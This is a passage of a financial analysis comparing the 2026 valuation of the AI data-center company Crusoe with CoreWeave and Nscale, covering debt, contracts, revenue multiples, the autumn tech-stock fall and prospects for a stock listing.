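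### Crusoe beside CoreWeave and Nscale

CoreWeave has been listed since March 2025 and is the largest company that specializes in renting out GPUs. Nscale builds AI data centers and fills them with chips it owns. It filed to list on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2026, and its filings give the best public view of a company at a stage similar to Crusoe's.

| | Crusoe | CoreWeave | Nscale |
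|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $30.9 billion (September 2026) | about $61 billion (April 2026 price) | $14.6 billion (March 2026) |
| Debt | $11.5 billion in known loan limits, mostly at Abilene (October 2026) | $46.9 billion (September 2026) | $5.5 billion (September 2026) |
| Latest revenue | about $500 million (2025) | $3.66 billion (July to September 2026) | $307.5 million (January to September 2026) |
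| Revenue expected for 2026 | $2.0 billion to $2.2 billion | $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion | about $0.5 billion |
| Contracted value | over $140 billion (September 2026) | $132.5 billion (September 2026) | $103.4 billion (September 2026 filing) |
| Power in operation | 0.9 GW (September 2026) | 0.59 GW (September 2025) | about 0.05 GW (estimate) |
| Power under contract | over 6 GW (November 2026) | 2.9 GW (September 2025) | about 0.9 GW (estimate) |

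The CoreWeave results come from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). The company's loss of $709 million, or $1.27 a share, implies about 558 million shares, and the table values each at $109, the price Jane Street paid in April. CoreWeave's power figures are a year older than the rest. Its revenue rose 168% in that year, so if its power grew as fast, it would have had about 1.6 GW running by September 2026.

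Nscale's valuation comes from *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Nscale's power figures are estimates that assume two kilowatts for each GPU it reports. Its 2026 revenue figure assumes that the fourth quarter matches the third, but Nscale is growing so fast that the true number will probably be higher.

Nebius, the Amsterdam cloud company that borrowed against its GPUs, also had contracts worth far more than its revenue. In November 2025 it had contracts worth $17.4 billion with Microsoft and about $3 billion with Meta, while its revenue for the previous quarter was $146 million. Those figures are too old to compare fairly with Crusoe's price.

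### What Nscale had to disclose

Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, or about $7 for every dollar of revenue. An amended filing on 12 November extended the figures to September. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* reports a nine-month loss of $1.69 billion and cautions that auditors had not yet reviewed the numbers.

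About half of that loss, $838 million, came from operations. The other $854 million came from interest and other non-operating items, which is typical of a company that borrows for sites before they open. But Nscale's revenue between July and September was about $167 million, more than in the whole first half.

The filings also give some detail on Nscale's contracted value, which totaled $103.4 billion. Its August contract with the AI developer Anthropic is worth $44.6 billion, or 43% of that total if Nscale had already counted it. Another customer, the robot maker Figure AI, agreed to rent up to 100,000 GPUs, and Nscale is taking a stake in Figure as part of the deal. The stake makes the contract look less like independent demand, and critics object to Nvidia's investments in its customers for much the same reason.

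Many of Nscale's contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning customers owe the money whether or not they use the computers. That protects Nscale from changes in demand but not from a customer's failure, and one customer supplied 52% of its revenue in the first half.

Crusoe is further along than Nscale, with many times as much power in operation, so it probably loses less per dollar of revenue. But its prospectus could still show a loss that surprises people who know only the $140 billion figure.

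### Two ratios that disagree

| | Crusoe | CoreWeave | Nscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares per dollar of 2026 revenue | $14 to $15 | about $4.60 | about $31 |
| Value of the shares per dollar of contracted value | 22 cents | 46 cents | 14 cents |
| Contracted value per dollar of 2026 revenue | $64 to $70 | about $10 | about $220 |

The last row largely explains the other two. CoreWeave already turns a good part of its contracts into revenue each year. Most of Crusoe's and Nscale's contracts are for sites that don't earn anything yet, so their revenue is small compared with both their contracts and their share values. Nscale's 14 cents is also too low, because its valuation dates from before the Anthropic deal.

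Revenue is a poor basis for comparing a landlord with a cloud company that owns chips. The next table shows where one dollar of yearly revenue goes in each business. The landlord has Abilene's building costs and a rent of $1.6 billion a year per gigawatt, with running costs of 10% and buildings that last 30 years. The cloud company buys $40,000 chips that last five years and rents out 75% of their hours at $2.82 an hour. Both borrow 64% of the cost at 7%.

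| Per dollar of yearly revenue | Landlord | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the buildings or chips | $7.80 | $2.16 |
| Running costs each year | $0.10 | $0.27 |
| One year's wear | $0.26 | $0.43 |
| Profit before interest | $0.64 | $0.30 |
| Interest in the first year | $0.35 | $0.10 |
| Profit after interest | $0.29 | $0.20 |

A dollar of rent leaves about twice as much profit before interest as a dollar of cloud income, and nearly one and a half times as much after interest. Crusoe's mix of the two therefore deserves a higher multiple of revenue than CoreWeave's. But even if all of Crusoe's revenue were rent, this example would justify a multiple about twice CoreWeave's. The Series F investors paid three times CoreWeave's multiple, and the rest of the difference is a bet on Crusoe's growth.

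Contracted value has the opposite problem, because it counts distant payments in full. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar paid over a 15-year lease is worth 51 cents today, or 42 cents if the payments start two years late. CoreWeave has reported a weighted average contract length of about five years, rather than the three that Global Data Center Hub gives. A dollar paid over five years is worth 76 cents. Timing alone should therefore make contracts like Crusoe's leases worth 55% to 67% as much per dollar as CoreWeave's. In the table, Crusoe's figure is 48% of CoreWeave's, so timing accounts for most of the gap.

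Crusoe is therefore less of a bargain than 22 cents suggests. It also has to pay for most of the buildings needed for its contracts, while CoreWeave has already spent much more of its money.

### What the price requires by 2028

To earn 15% a year until the end of 2028, the Series F investors would need Crusoe's shares to be worth about $43 billion in total by then, or 7.7 times the $5.5 billion of revenue that Crusoe projects for that year. At CoreWeave's multiple of about 4.6, the shares would be worth only $25 billion, less than this round's valuation of about $30.9 billion.

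Nichols published the projection three months before news of the Jane Street contract, so it may leave out that revenue, which could add $2.6 billion a year by 2028. Including it would bring revenue to $8.1 billion and lower the required multiple to 5.3. A company with many long leases could plausibly be worth that, but Crusoe would have to meet its projections in full, and it has already missed one by half. It will probably also sell more shares to pay for its campuses, which would spread the value among more owners.

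### Contracts, tenants and power

Lochmiller bases his case for the company on demand, which he says "has never been greater". The signed contracts support him, but according to The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Touts Contracted AI Infrastructure Capacity Nears 5 GW* (2026), Crusoe disclosed no financial terms for that capacity. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that large companies want Crusoe's campuses, but much less confident that Crusoe will earn a good profit on them. Segal and colleagues list a projected return of 3.7 times the money invested in a data center over ten years, or about 14% a year. That would be a good return, but no Crusoe campus has yet operated for even two years.

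Crusoe's tenants are financially strong. Google, Microsoft and Jane Street can all pay their bills from existing profits, and Oracle owes rent at Abilene even if OpenAI stops paying for the computers. Nichols objects that Crusoe has so few tenants that one customer's decision can change its prospects.

Two events in 2026 tested his point. Crusoe found Microsoft as a replacement within weeks when Oracle and OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion, but it lost the Wyoming project when Google decided to develop that site itself. The outcomes probably differed because Crusoe controlled the Abilene site but not the Wyoming one. Dependence on a few customers is most dangerous where Crusoe can't offer the site to someone else.

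Nichols also argues that electricity limits the industry more than chips do, so a company that can find or generate it has an advantage. Kearl, the Enverus analyst, expects the opposite by 2030, with too few chips to fill all the planned buildings. Microsoft's quick decision at Abilene suggests Nichols was right about the spring of 2026. But a 15-year lease will outlast the shortage, and later customers will pay less for power if utilities and turbine makers catch up. Crusoe's advantage is therefore worth most on contracts it signs in the next few years.

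### Construction, debt and falling prices

About 85% of Crusoe's contracted capacity was not yet operating in the fall of 2026. Supporters can point to Abilene, where Crusoe built faster than its rivals offered to and where, according to the company, OpenAI trained its Astra model. Its record there is good but short, and includes months of delay and a serious cooling failure. Crusoe now has to repeat the work at several campuses at once.

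Nichols writes that Crusoe has "a debt load that would make a utility blink". His largest example is the $7.1 billion construction loan for Abilene. Crusoe's joint venture owes that money, so the loan threatens Crusoe's shareholders less than it would if Crusoe itself owed it.

CoreWeave's borrowing costs are good evidence that lenders see less risk in debt tied to customer contracts. The company expects to pay 7% to 7.5% on a new loan of this kind, about half the yield on its ordinary high-risk bonds. Its finance chief said it would not issue more unsecured debt from its parent company through 2027 at current rates.

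But cheaper loans don't remove the problem. CoreWeave made $207 million from operations in the third quarter but spent $846 million on interest, so it lost money even though its revenue was growing rapidly. One analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". Crusoe could end up in the same position if it borrows heavily for chips before customers start paying.

Chip owners also face the danger that computing gets cheaper. Nichols notes that GPU rental rates have already fallen from roughly $8 an hour to $2, but Tunguz and Crusoe's own price list show that rates for several chips rose again in 2026. Crusoe faces this risk mostly in its cloud business, where the Jane Street contract reduces it. A long fall in rates would eventually hurt its landlord business too, because tenants would have less reason to lease new buildings or renew existing leases.

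Demand is the strongest argument for the price, and profit is the weakest. At $30.9 billion, investors were paying for several campuses as if Crusoe had a good chance of finishing them on schedule, with little allowance for delays like those it had already had.

### The fall in AI shares

Technology stocks fell within weeks of the round. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October as investors worried about an AI bubble, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes that fall to doubts about how companies would finance their AI spending and what returns it would bring, and to fear that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

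CoreWeave reported revenue above analysts' forecasts on 10 November, and its shares rose more than 7% in after-hours trading. But the PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St., and Xinhua reported another drop in technology shares on 4 December. That left the Nasdaq about 12% below its October record.

If Crusoe's shares had fallen by the same percentages, the Series F price of $205.97 and the valuation would have changed as follows:

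| Comparison | Fall | Crusoe's valuation | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, October record to 4 December | 12% | $27.2 billion | $181 |
| PHLX chip index, October and November | 25% | $23.2 billion | $154 |
| CoreWeave, October | 40% | $18.5 billion | $124 |

Even the lowest of these prices is well above the $84.01 Series E investors paid a year earlier. All three periods begin in October, so they exclude any change in the two weeks after Crusoe's announcement on 17 September.

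CoreWeave is the closest match to Crusoe's business, but the 40% fall in its share price probably overstates the effect on Crusoe because CoreWeave has much more debt. At April's share price, CoreWeave's shares and debt together came to about $108 billion. A 40% fall in the shares would reduce that total by $24 billion, or 23%. Crusoe's known loan limits outside Abilene total only $1.85 billion. If the combined value of Crusoe's shares and debt also fell 23%, its shares would lose about 24%, close to the chip index's fall. Counting part of the Abilene debt would make the loss somewhat larger.

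There are also reasons to expect a bigger fall. More of Crusoe's value depends on buildings that don't exist yet, and it needs lenders and investors willing to fund them. The $700 million loan from Neuberger, announced on 22 October in the middle of the sell-off, suggests lenders were still willing to lend, at least for equipment they could resell.

Private share prices are little help here. Forge put a Crusoe share at $223.51 on 3 November, close to the $224.54 that Benzinga's *Crusoe’s Private-Market Price Has Soared 670% in a Year* (2026) reported for 23 August. Forge's price did not change over the month in which CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40%. This is more likely because there were few or no new trades than because investors had more confidence in Crusoe.

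A reasonable guess is that Crusoe would have been worth $23 billion to $27 billion in early December by the method that gave $30.9 billion in September. That guess need not be tested until Crusoe sells more shares, but fund managers that own shares must estimate their value in the meantime and may report lower figures.

### Talks about a listing

Crusoe has been discussing a stock market listing for at least a year. In December 2025, ION Analytics reported that Crusoe was talking to banks about going public as early as 2026. Lochmiller would not comment on the date but said that public markets would be an "interesting way" to fund the company. The same month, Crusoe hired a chief financial and operating officer, Michael Gordon, who had helped take the software company MongoDB public. In March, Axios described the coming funding round as Crusoe's last before a listing, which people in the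 industry widely expected in 2026.

Axios (2026) reported that by 17 August Crusoe was meeting with Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. One source said the "bake-off", in which banks compete to manage a listing, had not formally begun. JPMorgan already has a large interest in Crusoe because it led the lending for Abilene.

Crusoe was still private in November and had not announced a listing. The plan may still be going ahead, since American rules let a company send its first draft prospectus to regulators confidentially. But the $3.9 billion from the Series F gives Crusoe time to wait for a better market.

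Other companies are closer to going public than Crusoe. BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026) reported that SB Energy, a data center developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, filed for an American listing on 1 September after its revenue rose 66.4% in the first half of the year. Nscale had hoped to raise up to $3 billion, but its amended filing in November still had no price range. The price investors eventually accept for Nscale would be the most useful new evidence about Crusoe's, because both companies have contracts worth far more than their revenue.
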